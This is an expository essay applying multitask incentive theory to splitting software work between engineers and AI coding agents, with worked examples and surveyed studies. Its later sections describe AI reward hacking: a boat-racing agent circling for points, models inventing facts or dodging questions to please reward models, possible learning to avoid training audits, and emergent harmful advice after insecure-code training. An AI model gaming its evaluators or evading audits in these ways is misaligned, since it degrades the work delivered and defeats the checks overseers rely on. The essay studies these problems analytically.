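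Dumont, Fortin and colleagues (2008), in *Physicians' Multitasking and Incentives*, followed 2,120 specialists from 1996 to 2000, of whom 423 switched from the old fees. They compared each physician's work before and after the reform, and used the physicians who kept the old fees to allow for general trends. Simply comparing the two groups would have been misleading, because the switchers had provided fewer services than their colleagues even before the reform.

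Switching reduced the volume of billable services by 6.15% and the hours spent seeing patients by 2.57%. Time per service rose by 3.58%, or by 3.81% according to Dumont and colleagues' published abstract. Time spent on teaching and administration, which the old system didn't pay for, rose by 7.9%. The switchers had previously spent about 8.3 hours a week on these duties, so the increase was roughly forty minutes a week.

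All of these changes are in the direction the theory predicts, but the reform both weakened a reward and added a daily payment that covered teaching and administration. Physicians therefore gave up less income to do that work and were now also paid for it. The estimates apply only to physicians who chose the new system, and physicians forced into it might have responded differently.

Longer appointments do not necessarily mean better care, and Dumont and colleagues acknowledge that their measure includes time between patients. Echevin and Fortin (2023) studied how Quebec's mixed pay affected readmissions, deaths and the length of hospital stays, and found that the effects varied by physician specialty.

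### The contracts that companies choose

Holmstrom and Milgrom draw their evidence instead from the contracts that companies choose. Besides the sales forces and restaurant chains in the previous section, they mention publications that pay freelance writers by the word and staff reporters a fixed wage.

The theory can explain Anderson and Schmittlein's sales-force evidence in at least two ways. When sales are hard to measure, a company may employ its salespeople so that it can give them weak incentives. Or it may employ them to stop them from selling competing products on commission, which an employer can forbid more easily than a client can. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention both explanations, and the pattern of employment is consistent with either.

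The franchise comparison shows that restaurant chains avoid paying their own managers by results, but it too leaves open what those managers would neglect if they were paid that way. The experiments on factory workers and teachers are therefore better evidence of distortion, although they provide little evidence on whether companies choose the best contract in response.

### When to expect a large distortion

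Before their own experiment, Hong and colleagues reviewed earlier studies. The results were mixed, and many of the studies found little or no loss of quality. They argue that employers in most of these studies could see the unrewarded part of the work. In Lazear's study of windshield installers on piece rates, for example, workers had to replace faulty installations at their own expense. Hossain and List had also tested a quantity bonus in one of the same Chinese factories, on tasks where managers could observe quality, and found no loss of quality.

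An experiment by Chetty, Saez and Sandor provides a neater comparison because it concerns two parts of the same job. They paid referees at an economics journal to submit reports before a deadline, and the reports arrived much faster. The referees' recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before, but their anonymous comments to the papers' authors became slightly shorter.

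The payments team might therefore keep writing readable code if a colleague reads some of the repairs and knows who wrote them, even if nobody's pay depends on her opinion.

Whether the tasks compete matters at least as much as whether the worker has spare time. The factory workers on flat wages had enough spare capacity to raise output by a fifth after an encouraging letter, but they still made more mistakes under the bonus. Packing an alarm carefully takes longer, whereas a child who reads better can also learn more from a social studies textbook. Fixing faults and keeping code readable are probably closer to the alarm example, at least when the engineer is in a hurry.

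Stronger rewards should also cause more distortion, but the evidence for this is indirect. The factory bonus was worth about 40% of ordinary pay and harmed quality, while the Indian teachers' bonus was worth about 3% and did no measurable harm. The jobs were so different that the size of the bonus may explain little of the difference in results. A better test would offer bonuses of several sizes for the same job.

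The evidence on professional norms is weaker still. Hong and colleagues cite one experiment in which a generous piece rate led workers to improve quality, although their pay didn't depend on quality, and another in which a generous flat wage improved the quality of data entry. In Quebec, physicians who lost nearly three fifths of their fee per service cut their services by only about 6%, which might reflect a sense of duty to patients or just the number of patients waiting to be seen. Most of Chicago's teachers apparently didn't help their pupils cheat (an estimated 4–5% did), but the estimate doesn't show how many thought cheating was wrong and how many were afraid of getting caught.

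## Dividing work into jobs by how well it can be measured

If an engineer neglects the readability of her code, her company can change her tasks as well as her pay. In the second half of their 1991 paper, Holmstrom and Milgrom ask how a principal should divide many tasks between two agents when some are harder to measure than others.

Their model has two identical agents, whose hours of work are interchangeable, and a great many small tasks, each with its own measure and independent noise. The principal has already decided how much attention each task needs and wants the work done at the lowest total cost, counting both the agents' effort and the charge for risk. As before, giving an agent incentive strength α on a task whose measure has noise variance σ² adds ½rα²σ² to the risk charge.

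### One agent for each task

According to Proposition 5, the principal should never make both agents responsible for the same task by paying both according to its measure. An agent works on a task only if α covers the cost of his last unit of attention, and that cost depends on how much he works in total, not on how much he works on this task. Each agent therefore needs the full reward even when they share the task, so the noise in its measure affects both agents' pay in full.

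Suppose two engineers share two tasks equally, each task has a noise variance of 1, r is 1, and both engineers need α = 2. Each engineer adds ½ × 2² × 1 = 2 to the charge for each task, for a total of 8. If each engineer takes one whole task instead, the charge falls to 4, while both engineers work as much as before and both tasks get as much attention. The proof of Proposition 5 applies the same reassignment to any set of shared tasks.

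*Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (2025) reaches a related conclusion for a different reason: replacing part of a worker's job with AI offers the company no clear advantage over leaving the job whole. In its model, letting AI do a fraction of a worker's tasks reduces the worker's effort but also makes shirking harder to detect, because the AI's share still gets done. If AI does 60% of the tasks, the next worker in line notices shirking only 40% of the time.

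### Sorting tasks by how noisy their measures are

Under Proposition 6, if one agent works more than the other, that agent should get the tasks that are easiest to measure, and the other should get the hardest.

Suppose five tasks each need one unit of attention. Two have a noise variance of 9 and three have a variance of 1. Agent 1 does two tasks and agent 2 does three, and both have risk aversion r = 1. As before, an agent who can move attention freely between tasks needs the same α on all of them. Working t units in total costs an agent ½t², so the marginal cost is t, and agent 1 needs α = 2 while agent 2 needs α = 3.

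| Agent 1's two tasks | Agent 1's charge for risk | Agent 2's charge for risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both noisy | ½ × 4 × 18 = 36 | ½ × 9 × 3 = 13.5 | 49.5 |
| One noisy, one quiet | ½ × 4 × 10 = 20 | ½ × 9 × 11 = 49.5 | 69.5 |
| Both quiet | ½ × 4 × 2 = 4 | ½ × 9 × 19 = 85.5 | 89.5 |

The effort costs 6.5 in every case, so only the charge for risk matters. This charge is lowest when the noisy measures affect the pay of the agent with the weaker reward.

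When tasks differ in size, the principal should rank them by σ²/(μ′²t), where σ² is the variance of a task's measure, t is the attention the task needs, and μ′ is how much the measure rises with one more unit of attention. If μ′ is 1 for two tasks, one with a variance of 9 that needs nine units of attention ranks equally with one that has a variance of 1 and needs one unit. The larger task adds more noise to an agent's pay but also fills much more of the job.

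### Different jobs for identical agents

According to Proposition 7, giving the two agents similar jobs is never the best arrangement if some tasks are harder to measure than others. Similar jobs might seem fairest, and no more expensive, when both agents work equally hard, because they then need the same α and the charge for risk doesn't depend on who does which tasks.

Adding a third noisy task to the example gives three tasks of each kind. With three tasks each, both agents need α = 3. The effort costs 9 and the charge for risk is 135, for a total of 144. If agent 1 instead does two noisy tasks at α = 2, and agent 2 does the third noisy task and all the quiet ones at α = 4, the effort costs 10 and the charge for risk is 36 + 96 = 132, for a total of 142. The saving of 2 is small because each task is a large part of a job.

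A more general argument divides many small tasks between two agents. If their jobs are equal in size and agent 1 has the noisiest tasks, moving one small task to agent 2 barely changes the total cost of effort, because both agents' last unit of work cost the same. The move slightly weakens agent 1's rewards and slightly strengthens agent 2's. Since agent 1's tasks are noisier, the total pay needed to compensate the agents for risk falls. At the optimum, the agent with the easily measured job has stronger rewards and more work.

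Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a similar result by Minahan. In Minahan's model, the principal can reward only the sum of the measures in a job, and it is also better not to mix tasks that are easy to measure with ones that are hard to measure.

### Dividing work between people and AI

If one of the two agents is an AI agent that fixes faults and writes readable code exactly as well as the engineer, Proposition 7 still favours giving one of them the easily measured work. The argument for limiting AI agents to measurable work therefore doesn't depend on their being worse at other work.

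However, the proposition doesn't determine which of two identical agents should get which job, so the company needs another reason to give the measurable work to the AI agent. One reason is that developers train AI systems on results they can score. Another is that an engineer on a fixed salary may do a fair amount of upkeep because she cares about it, and the company may have less reason to expect this of an AI agent.

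The charge for risk doesn't apply to an AI agent, which has no income and needs no compensation for bad luck. In the five-task example, suppose agent 1 is still an engineer, but agent 2 is an AI agent with r = 0. The charge is now 36 if the engineer does the noisy tasks and 4 if she does two quiet ones. Taken literally, this means the AI agent should do the noisy tasks. If both agents are AI agents, every division of the work has a charge of zero, and the proofs of Propositions 5 to 7 give no reason to prefer one division over another based on how well tasks can be measured.

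This conclusion is sensible for noise, since developers can average a noisy score over many attempts. But averaging doesn't capture what a measure leaves out, so an AI agent's task counts as hard to measure here if its measure is missing, distorted or easy to manipulate.

Holmstrom and Milgrom note that manipulation can take the place of risk in their model. Suppose an agent can raise the measure by m without doing useful work, at a cost of m²/(2k), where a larger k means that the measure is easier to manipulate. The agent does this until the last unit costs α, which wastes ½kα². This has the same form as the charge for risk, with k in place of rσ². If two of the five measures have k = 9 and the others have k = 1, the totals in the table are unchanged. The principal should then attach the strongest rewards to the measures that are hardest to manipulate. Manipulation seems a better basis than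 risk aversion for applying the propositions to AI agents, which have been known to hack their rewards.

Competition for attention is also a reason to split the work, even without risk or manipulation. Suppose each of two engineers willingly does one unit of work a day, and working t units costs her ½(t − 1)². A unit of repairs is worth 1. Nobody can measure upkeep, but the service needs one unit of it every day. If both engineers do both tasks, the company has to pay them fixed salaries, like the home contractor, and gets one unit of each task. If one engineer does only repairs, the company can set her α to 1. She then does two units, while her colleague still does one unit of upkeep on a fixed salary. The extra unit of repairs is worth 1 and costs ½ in effort.

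This argument also applies to AI agents if rewarding an agent for one task makes it neglect another. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) makes this assumption when it applies multitask theory to AI systems.

Specialization isn't always best, even when agents are indifferent to risk. Balmaceda's *Optimal Task Assignments* (2014) studies such agents when their pay depends on a single combined measure. Specialized jobs let the principal obtain any division of effort she wants. Jobs that mix tasks allow fewer divisions, but she pays less for the ones they allow and, with some exceptions, prefers mixed jobs.

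Separating jobs can also weaken informal agreements. Much of what people do at work depends on promises that no court would enforce, such as an understanding that careful upkeep will count towards a promotion. In the model in *On Multitasking and Job Design in Relational Contracts* (Ishihara, 2020), dividing tasks among several agents reduces the misallocation of effort but makes such promises harder to sustain, so separation is best only if the parties care enough about their future dealings.

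### Where a job can be divided

Holmstrom and Milgrom call their model a first pass and concede that it exaggerates how freely the principal can group tasks by measurability. Quantity and quality, for example, often can't be separated. When tasks are large and vary in size, keeping workloads similar may matter more than sorting tasks by measurability, which could reverse some of the results.

The model also assumes that the errors in different measures are unrelated. If the same run of difficult faults affects two tasks, giving them to different agents lets the principal compare the agents and discount their shared bad luck. This can be a reason to separate two tasks that are equally easy to measure.

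A more serious omission, at least for the payments team, is the possibility that tasks support each other, as repairing code and tidying it can. Corts (2007) cites later research by Hemmer and by Besanko, Regibeau and Rockett in which such spillovers can make it better to organize work so that people cooperate.

Spillovers also limit what a company gains by automating part of a job. In the model in *Workflows and Automation*, doing one task makes a worker more productive at related tasks. Automating the first few tasks in a closely related group has little or no effect on output, because workers keep doing some of those tasks to stay good at the others. Automating the rest of the group has a larger effect.

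Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, distinguish jobs by how costly it is to separate their tasks. In a weak bundle, AI takes over some tasks and the person's job becomes narrower. In a strong bundle, AI helps the person do the whole job. Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), a summary of a talk by Garicano, lists three things that can hold a bundle together: the need to synchronize actions, knowledge gained in one task that helps with another, and outcomes that can only be measured jointly. Joint measurement is especially awkward for a principal who wants to divide work by measurability. If she gives the parts of a service to different agents but can observe only whether the whole service works, she can't tell which of them did badly.

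Even when a company can divide a job, someone has to explain the unfinished work to the next person. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model this as a hand-off cost that depends on where the break occurs. A short description is enough when a stage is complete, such as a finished design, but someone who takes over partway through a stage has to reconstruct what the previous worker had in mind. For example, a professor wipes her own board, although a less expensive worker could do it, because finding and instructing that worker would hold up the lecture.

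In Demirer and colleagues' model, a worker's wage rises with the skills her job requires, so narrow jobs save money if hand-offs take no time. In an example with three tasks, giving each task to a specialist costs 9 without hand-offs. When hand-offs take time, the same arrangement costs 18.5, while giving the first two tasks to one worker costs 18. Demirer and colleagues assume these hand-off times rather than measure them. They expect AI to shorten some hand-offs by summarizing what the previous worker did. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, similarly argues that AI can change how companies group tasks by reducing the loss of context between workers, even if it automates nothing.

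Avoiding a hand-off can be a reason to give AI a step that a person would do better. In another of Demirer and colleagues' examples, AI succeeds at three consecutive steps with probabilities of 0.95, 0.3 and 0.9. A person would normally do the middle step, which takes her 6 units of time. But if AI does all three steps and a person checks only the final result, which takes 4 units, the expected time is 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or about 15.6 units. If each step instead goes to whoever would finish it sooner on its own, the expected time is 35.4 units, mainly because the first step then takes a person 25 units whether she does it herself or checks the AI's attempt.

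This saving depends on the final check catching failures in the earlier steps. Suppose an AI agent finds the cause of a fault, decides how to organize the repair, and writes the code. If the company checks only whether the tests pass, it will detect a wrong diagnosis but not a poorly organized repair. The company may then delegate the part of the job it cannot measure because a single check is convenient.

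### Splitting the payments job

The payments team can separate some kinds of upkeep from repairs more easily than others. Whoever writes a repair also decides how readable its code is, but someone else can reorganize older code later.

Suppose the company nevertheless gives all repairs to an AI agent and all upkeep to its engineer. Say she used to spend 60 minutes on a repair and another 20 tidying the code while she still had it in mind. Now the AI agent makes the repair, and she spends 45 minutes working out what it changed and why, then 20 tidying. This saves her 15 minutes. But if her tidying breaks the repair a quarter of the time and both have to start again, her average time rises to 65/0.75, or about 87 minutes, which is longer than the 80 she took to do the whole job herself.

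The company could easily miss this, because every returned repair adds to the number of faults the AI agent has fixed. The engineer may also gradually lose track of how the service works. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) calls this cognitive debt, the loss of understanding that occurs when AI agents change a system faster than people can follow. An engineer with this problem will take longer to read each repair, which makes every later hand-off slower.

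Recent experiments give some idea of how much AI agents' repairs harm later work. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks from 50 real software projects. They had AI agents attempt each later task twice, once on code with the original developers' earlier changes and once on code with the agents' own. The agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own changes.

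The cause was mostly faults that tests could detect. Two thirds of the code that agents inherited from themselves already failed hidden tests for earlier tasks. When the inherited code passed all of these tests and the next task still needed doing, the agents did about as well as on the developers' code, with an estimated difference of 2.7 points in favour of their own code (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 6.1). Much of the harm from inheriting an AI agent's work may therefore be measurable. However, the sequences were short, and the next worker was always another AI agent. A human engineer might find the same code much harder to follow.

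Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) give more reason for concern about the code itself in *SlopCodeBench*. They had 15 AI models write programs and extend them over three to eight stages. In 77% of runs, a growing share of the complexity ended up in functions that were already complicated. Instructions to write clean code improved the initial quality but did not slow the decline, and they increased the cost of each stage by 12.1% on average and reduced correctness by 2.3 percentage points. Orlanski and colleagues measured the structure of the code, while Pan and colleagues measured whether an agent could complete the next task. Both results can be true if code has to deteriorate over more than three small changes before it hinders an AI agent.

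The payments company may do better to divide the service into parts than to separate repairs from upkeep. Tomašev and colleagues observe that tasks that need little outside context are easier to isolate and delegate. The receipt page is a good candidate, since tests can cover most of what matters there and untidy code does limited harm. The AI agent could do all the work on that page, while the engineer does both repairs and upkeep on the code that records payments. Each part would then have one party responsible for it, and no repair would change hands halfway. But the engineer's job would still combine work the company can measure with work it can't, so the company would have to keep her reward for repairs weak.

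## Whether the theory fits AI systems that bear no cost of effort

In the multitask theory, workers neglect some tasks because effort is a burden to them. But an AI agent earns no wage, doesn't dislike risk and never tires. Copies of it are cheap, so the company can start one on upkeep while another fixes faults.

In the 1991 formula, the terms for competition between tasks all come from C, the worker's cost of effort. If C is zero, the formula gives no answer, so it doesn't predict that distortion will disappear. The engineer stops adding attention to repairs when one more unit costs her α, and an agent without costs would never stop. Something else has to limit an AI agent's work, and the theory is useful only if that limit makes the parts of the job compete.

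Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, consider a more basic objection. Employees need a reason to serve the principal's interests because they have their own, but designers choose an AI system's goal, so the system should want what they want. They reply that the system acts on the reward function its designers wrote, which may differ from what they meant. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle targets that earned points without finishing the race, even though it had no reason to avoid effort.

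Easily made copies of an AI agent help only where a job can be divided, and writing a repair can't be separated from making it readable. An AI agent may also have an attitude to risk, though a different one from an employee's. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) gives the example of an assistant whose user leaves after a disruptive answer. The episode then ends for the assistant, but the user may continue to suffer from the damage. The paper concludes that such an agent's choices can conflict with its principal's preferences.

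### Substitutes for the cost of effort

Computation costs money, and whoever runs the model pays for it. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, model a buyer who pays an outside firm for work done with a language model. The buyer sees the quality of the result but not which model the firm used or how many tokens it spent, tokens being the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Quality rises with the number of tokens x towards a ceiling M:

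q = M(1 − e^(−kx))

The firm receives αq and pays c for each token, so it adds tokens until the next one costs more than it earns. Quality is then M(1 − τ/α), where τ = c/(Mk), and the buyer keeps the most by setting α = √τ. For example, if M is 80 and τ is 0.04, the buyer's best α is 0.2, which gives a quality of 64 and leaves the buyer 51.2. Doubling α raises quality to 72 but leaves the buyer only 43.2.

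If the buyer pays by the token instead, the firm has a reason to produce long answers and to use a cheaper AI model than the buyer expects. These are familiar problems between businesses, and the agent is the firm, which does bear costs. The economic model also has only one kind of quality, which the buyer can see, so it doesn't explain why an AI agent would neglect unmeasured work.

A fixed limit on resources can explain why a system neglects unmeasured work, even if it bears no cost of effort. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a system that optimizes an objective that includes only some of the things its designer values. Because resources are limited, getting more of one thing eventually requires giving up some of another. Theorem 1 states that if the system settles at a final state, everything the objective omits is at its lowest possible level.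 Otherwise, the system could still reduce an omitted attribute and use the freed resources to raise an included one.

Their example is a recommendation service with four valuable attributes, such as advertising revenue and the well-being of its community. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each attribute, for a total of 20. If the objective includes only two attributes and none can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 of each of those and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1.

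Training also has limits. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as a model's behaviour moves away from where it started. The model then maximizes

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, call 1/β the reward strength. The solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. In their example, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. With β = 1 and rewards of 1 and 2, the neutral answer rises to only 23%. With rewards of 0 and 3, it rises to 69%.

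The penalty plays the same role in this expression as the engineer's cost does in hers. It is lowest at the model's starting behaviour, just as the home contractor's cost is lowest at the hours he would work willingly. The good habits a model has before reward training therefore correspond to the useful work a person does without a bonus.

### Wang and Huang's model

The most direct application of the multitask theory to AI is Wang and Huang's *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, from March 2026. Its main result needs four axioms:

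- The quality of a piece of work has at least two dimensions.
- The evaluator covers fewer dimensions than there are.
- The system's behaviour responds to the evaluator's scores.
- The system has a finite budget of effort, such as computation, to divide among the dimensions.

Let w be the value of a dimension to the principal and r the weight the evaluator gives it. The system behaves as if it maximized total quality with these effective weights:

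scored dimension: λr + (1 − λ)w

unscored dimension: (1 − λ)w

λ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the scores, as opposed to the principal's real objective, drive the system's behaviour. Quality in each dimension depends only on the effort spent on that dimension, and each additional unit of effort adds less than the one before.

According to Proposition 1 of this paper, every unscored dimension gets no more effort than it would under the best division of the budget, and usually less, which lowers the total value of the work. This happens because the ratio of effective weight to true weight is 1 − λ for an unscored dimension and always higher for a scored one. If an unscored dimension got more than its best amount, every other dimension would have to get more too, which would exceed the budget.

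Suppose readable code and working repairs are equally valuable, quality is the square root of effort, the reward weight is 1, and the evaluator scores only repairs. At λ = ½, the effective weights are 1 for repairs and ½ for readable code. Because quality is the square root of effort, the system divides effort in proportion to the squares of the weights, so repairs get four times as much effort as readable code.

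| λ | Repairs / readable code, budget 100 | Total quality | Repairs / readable code, budget 200 | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 / 50 | 14.14 | 100 / 100 | 20.00 |
| ¼ | 64 / 36 | 14.00 | 128 / 72 | 19.80 |
| ½ | 80 / 20 | 13.42 | 160 / 40 | 18.97 |
| 1 | 100 / 0 | 10.00 | 200 / 0 | 14.14 |

At λ = ½, doubling the budget raises code quality from 4.5 to 6.3, but code quality still gets only one fifth of the effort. Its level also remains below the 7.1 that an even split of the smaller budget would achieve. The row for λ = 1 is the case Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study, in which the unscored part gets no effort however large the budget is.

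The share is constant because quality is assumed to rise with the square root of effort. If quality levels off instead, as in Sreenivas and Larson's model, the unscored part gets a larger share as computation increases, because the scored part has little left to gain. With quality equal to 1 − e^(−effort/50) and the same weights, readable code gets 33% of a budget of 100 and 41% of a budget of 200. So whether cheaper computation will reduce neglect depends on how quickly additional effort stops improving test results.

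Wang and Huang claim only that an AI system behaves as if it were maximizing something, which is a standard defence in economics. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) assigns AI agents a hidden cost of effort and assumes they are indifferent to risk, but it similarly claims only that an agent can behave as if it cared about future rewards. Wang and Huang propose to estimate λ by comparing a system's behaviour with and without evaluation. That comparison could miss a habit the system acquired in training and keeps when nobody is scoring it.

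They also propose an index, the effective weight divided by the true one, to predict which dimensions a system will favour. But their claim that a scored dimension gets too much effort whenever its reward weight exceeds its value is too strong. Suppose three equally valuable dimensions have reward weights of 1.2, 9 and none, again with λ = ½ and square roots. The best division gives each dimension a third of the budget, but the first gets less than 5% because the second gets nearly everything. So the index has to be compared across dimensions.

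A fifth axiom is that each tool an AI agent can use adds a dimension of quality, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If all pairs interact, ten tools give 55 dimensions and twenty give 210. If the evaluation budget only doubles when the tools go from ten to twenty, it covers about half the share of dimensions it covered before. Under Proposition 2, this share falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows at least with the square of the number of tools.

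This argument counts dimensions without weighting them by importance, and many pairs of tools may interact in ways no customer would notice. Wang and Huang also reject using one overall score, because a single number carries little information about many dimensions. But the principal's own objective in their model is a single number. An evaluator that tracked it accurately would cause no distortion, even if it didn't show which dimension had improved. The main difficulty is building such an evaluator.

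### Whether distortion is inevitable

Wang and Huang present reward hacking as inevitable under their axioms, with exceptions such as formal verification that covers every dimension. But they also assume that quality in each dimension depends only on the effort spent on it, which is more restrictive than the axioms suggest. Under this assumption, training on one dimension can never improve another, yet the bonus for maths and language in Andhra Pradesh apparently helped social studies too. Wang and Huang reply that connections between dimensions weaken the distortion but remove it only if they are perfect.

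That reply is correct if the comparison is with the best possible division of effort. A company deciding whether to use a trained model will care more about how it compares with the untrained one. Suppose training on repairs also makes the model better at understanding code, so that each unit of computation achieves more. In the example with λ = ½, readable code gets 20 units instead of 50. If training made every unit more than two and a half times as productive, the code would be more readable than under an even split before training, though still less readable than it could be.

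The formula for training with a penalty shows what determines the direction of the effect. Suppose 10% of a model's repairs are clean and 90% are tangled before training, and the reward is 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing:

- If clean and tangled repairs pass equally often, the share of clean repairs stays at 10%, however strong the reward is.
- If 50% of clean repairs and 80% of tangled ones pass, the share of clean repairs falls to 8.0% at β = 1 and approaches 6.5% as the reward grows stronger.
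- If the pass rates are the other way round, the share rises to 12.4% and approaches 15.1%.

In this calculation, the correlation between passing and tidiness replaces C12, which measured whether tasks compete in the engineer's costs. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) draws a similar parallel between tasks that raise or lower each other's costs and interactions among the features of an AI system's output. A developer could estimate the correlation before training by having someone read a few hundred repairs.

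Training can also cause harm in areas where competition for effort would not predict it. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, cite an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained a language model to write code with security flaws. When asked for advice about a troubled marriage, the model then suggested hiring an assassin. This result is one of Hadfield and Koh's reasons for doubting that economists can simply replace people with AI agents in existing economic models.

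### An experiment with imperfect reward models

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured how much of a model's improvement under an imperfect evaluator was real. They used small open models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, with one to two billion parameters. They built reward models, which learn from pairs of answers to predict which one is better, from the same base models. They then trained Qwen and Llama models against a Qwen or a Llama reward model and ran each of the four combinations three times. Both reward models chose the better answer in 79.8% of pairs.

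The stand-in for true quality was also a model-based estimate, though a better-informed one. It was the average score of two larger reward models, each with eight billion parameters. Separate language models acting as judges agreed with this average on about 86% of pairs.

The researchers call the part of a score that true quality doesn't support "rent", after the economists' term for income a firm gains by influencing its regulator. Between 41% and 66% of the improvement in the training score was rent. They also asked 300 factual questions and 300 about things that don't exist, such as invented laws and novels.

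| Model | Gain not backed by quality | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Details invented about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training by reward | – | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Llama before training by reward | – | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen, trained with Qwen reward model | 41% | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama, trained with Qwen reward model | 61% | 30% | 10% | 100% |
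| Qwen, trained with Llama reward model | 43% | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama, trained with Llama reward model | 66% | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Neither reward model could check facts. The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident, specific answers, and models trained with it invented details almost every time. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to signs of diligence, and models trained with it mostly explained how to look up the answer instead of giving it. Training thus distorted the models' answers toward what each reward model scored highly, as one would expect from Wang and Huang's effective weights.

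Training did not make models more likely to agree with a user's mistaken suggestion, because the reward models gave about the same score whether or not a model agreed. As with clean and tangled repairs that pass equally often, a fault that does not affect the score can persist without becoming more common.

Average true quality rose and then levelled off. In one run with the Qwen model and reward model, it peaked at step 370 of 600 and stayed flat while the training score kept rising. The largest fall from a peak in the main experiment was 0.10 standard deviations, so most of the later training didn't improve average quality but did it little measurable harm. Some large losses don't show up in the average, however. The Llama model trained with the Llama reward model had almost stopped answering factual questions.

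Wang, Du and colleagues attribute the levelling off to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. An exploratory run with a weaker penalty supports this, since true quality fell by 0.067, compared with at most 0.007 under two stronger penalties. But *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) reports that the penalty doesn't solve the problem when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge overestimates are not vanishingly rare. It also explains that developers often adjust the penalty during training to keep the distance from the starting model near a target.

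The models are far smaller than the ones companies use for programming. As a partial check, the researchers examined published versions of three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Elaborate formatting had accounted for about a third of the rent when the Qwen model was trained with the Qwen reward model, and it became more common in all three published models after training on preferences. This doesn't show that larger models would invent facts or avoid questions to the same extent.

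### Audits during training

The same researchers tested whether occasional checks against true quality would help. An audited answer received its true-quality score instead of the reward model's score, minus a fine if the two scores were unusually far apart. The researchers varied the chance of an audit and the size of the fine, keeping their product at 1.

Without audits, judges preferred the trained model's answer to the original one in 66.6% of comparisons. This rose to 67.2% with a 2% chance of an audit and a fine of 50, and to 71.4% with a 20% chance and a fine of 5, so frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with large ones. Using the true-quality score for every answer achieved 75.7%. Auditing 5% of answers achieved 68.0% without a fine and 70.9% with a fine of 20, so much of the benefit seems to come from the fine.

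A rare, very large fine makes the reward noisy. It produces an extreme signal for a few answers, and these signals dominate the adjustments to the model. This makes learning less reliable, at least when developers can't run enough attempts to average out the noise. The objection that AI systems don't mind risk is right that a model in training doesn't fear losing income, but it overlooks this effect on learning.

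The researchers also tried auditing only the answers on which two reward models disagreed by more than a fixed threshold. This achieved the best result of any partial audit, 73.1%, but used more audits than planned because the disagreements grew during training. Per audit, it was no more effective than choosing answers at random. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold. This may mean the model was learning to avoid audits, although the difference from random auditing could be due to chance.

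### What the deploying company controls

A bonus changes what an engineer does next month, but the reward for an AI system acts mainly in training, before the payments company uses it. The developer sets that reward for thousands of customers. Promising the AI agent $200 for each repair doesn't change the model's parameters. So only developers, and the few companies that train their own models, can follow the advice to weaken the reward for measurable work. Other companies can choose which tasks to delegate, what permissions to grant and which results to check.

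Selection is an exception, because a company that asks for 64 repairs and keeps the one that scores best favours high scores much as training does. When Wang, Du and colleagues selected the best of 64 answers this way, rent made up 42% of the gain with reward models trained on 5,000 pairs of answers, and 17% with models trained on 80,000.

A payoff described in words can also change what a model does. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) let models either keep a small reward or pay to discover a danger to another agent. He varied the cost and the model's share of the reward for the team's success. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol always helped when helping brought in slightly more than it cost, and never helped when it brought in slightly less.

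Other models were less driven by their own payoffs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 helped in 46.3% of the cases where it stood to lose, and Claude Fable 5 in 97.9%, although both answered every question about the payoffs correctly. But when Fable 5 played the full game, in which the other agent was not scripted, it paid for the information in 5.6% of cases when the cost was moderate and never when it was high. Whether a model acts against a stated incentive evidently depends on the setting.

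The fixed wage in the home contractor example works because the builder does as the homeowner asks when he has nothing to gain or lose. An AI agent trained to follow instructions seems ideal for this arrangement, since it loses nothing by writing readable code when asked, but the models in Malenfant's test behaved very differently from one another. When helping and not helping had exactly the same payoff, Opus 4.8 always helped, GPT-5.6 Sol helped in 69% of cases, and Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra helped in 3%. Malenfant was testing which way a model leans when payoffs are equal, whereas the homeowner can also state her wishes, so a direct instruction might have produced more uniform results.

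Training by reward may also leave an AI agent less indifferent than it appears. If tests alone determined its reward, it may have learned a habit of writing whatever passes them, which instructions then have to overcome. In Orlanski and colleagues' experiment, asking for clean code improved the first version but did not slow the later decline in quality.

### Incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield analyze faulty rewards using the economics of incomplete contracts. A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. People rarely write one because they can't foresee every circumstance, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify some conditions. Designers of reward functions face similar difficulties. They overlook possibilities, engineering time is expensive, and nobody knows how to turn some goals into a reward that a system can learn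 from. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty rewards are routine and mostly unavoidable.

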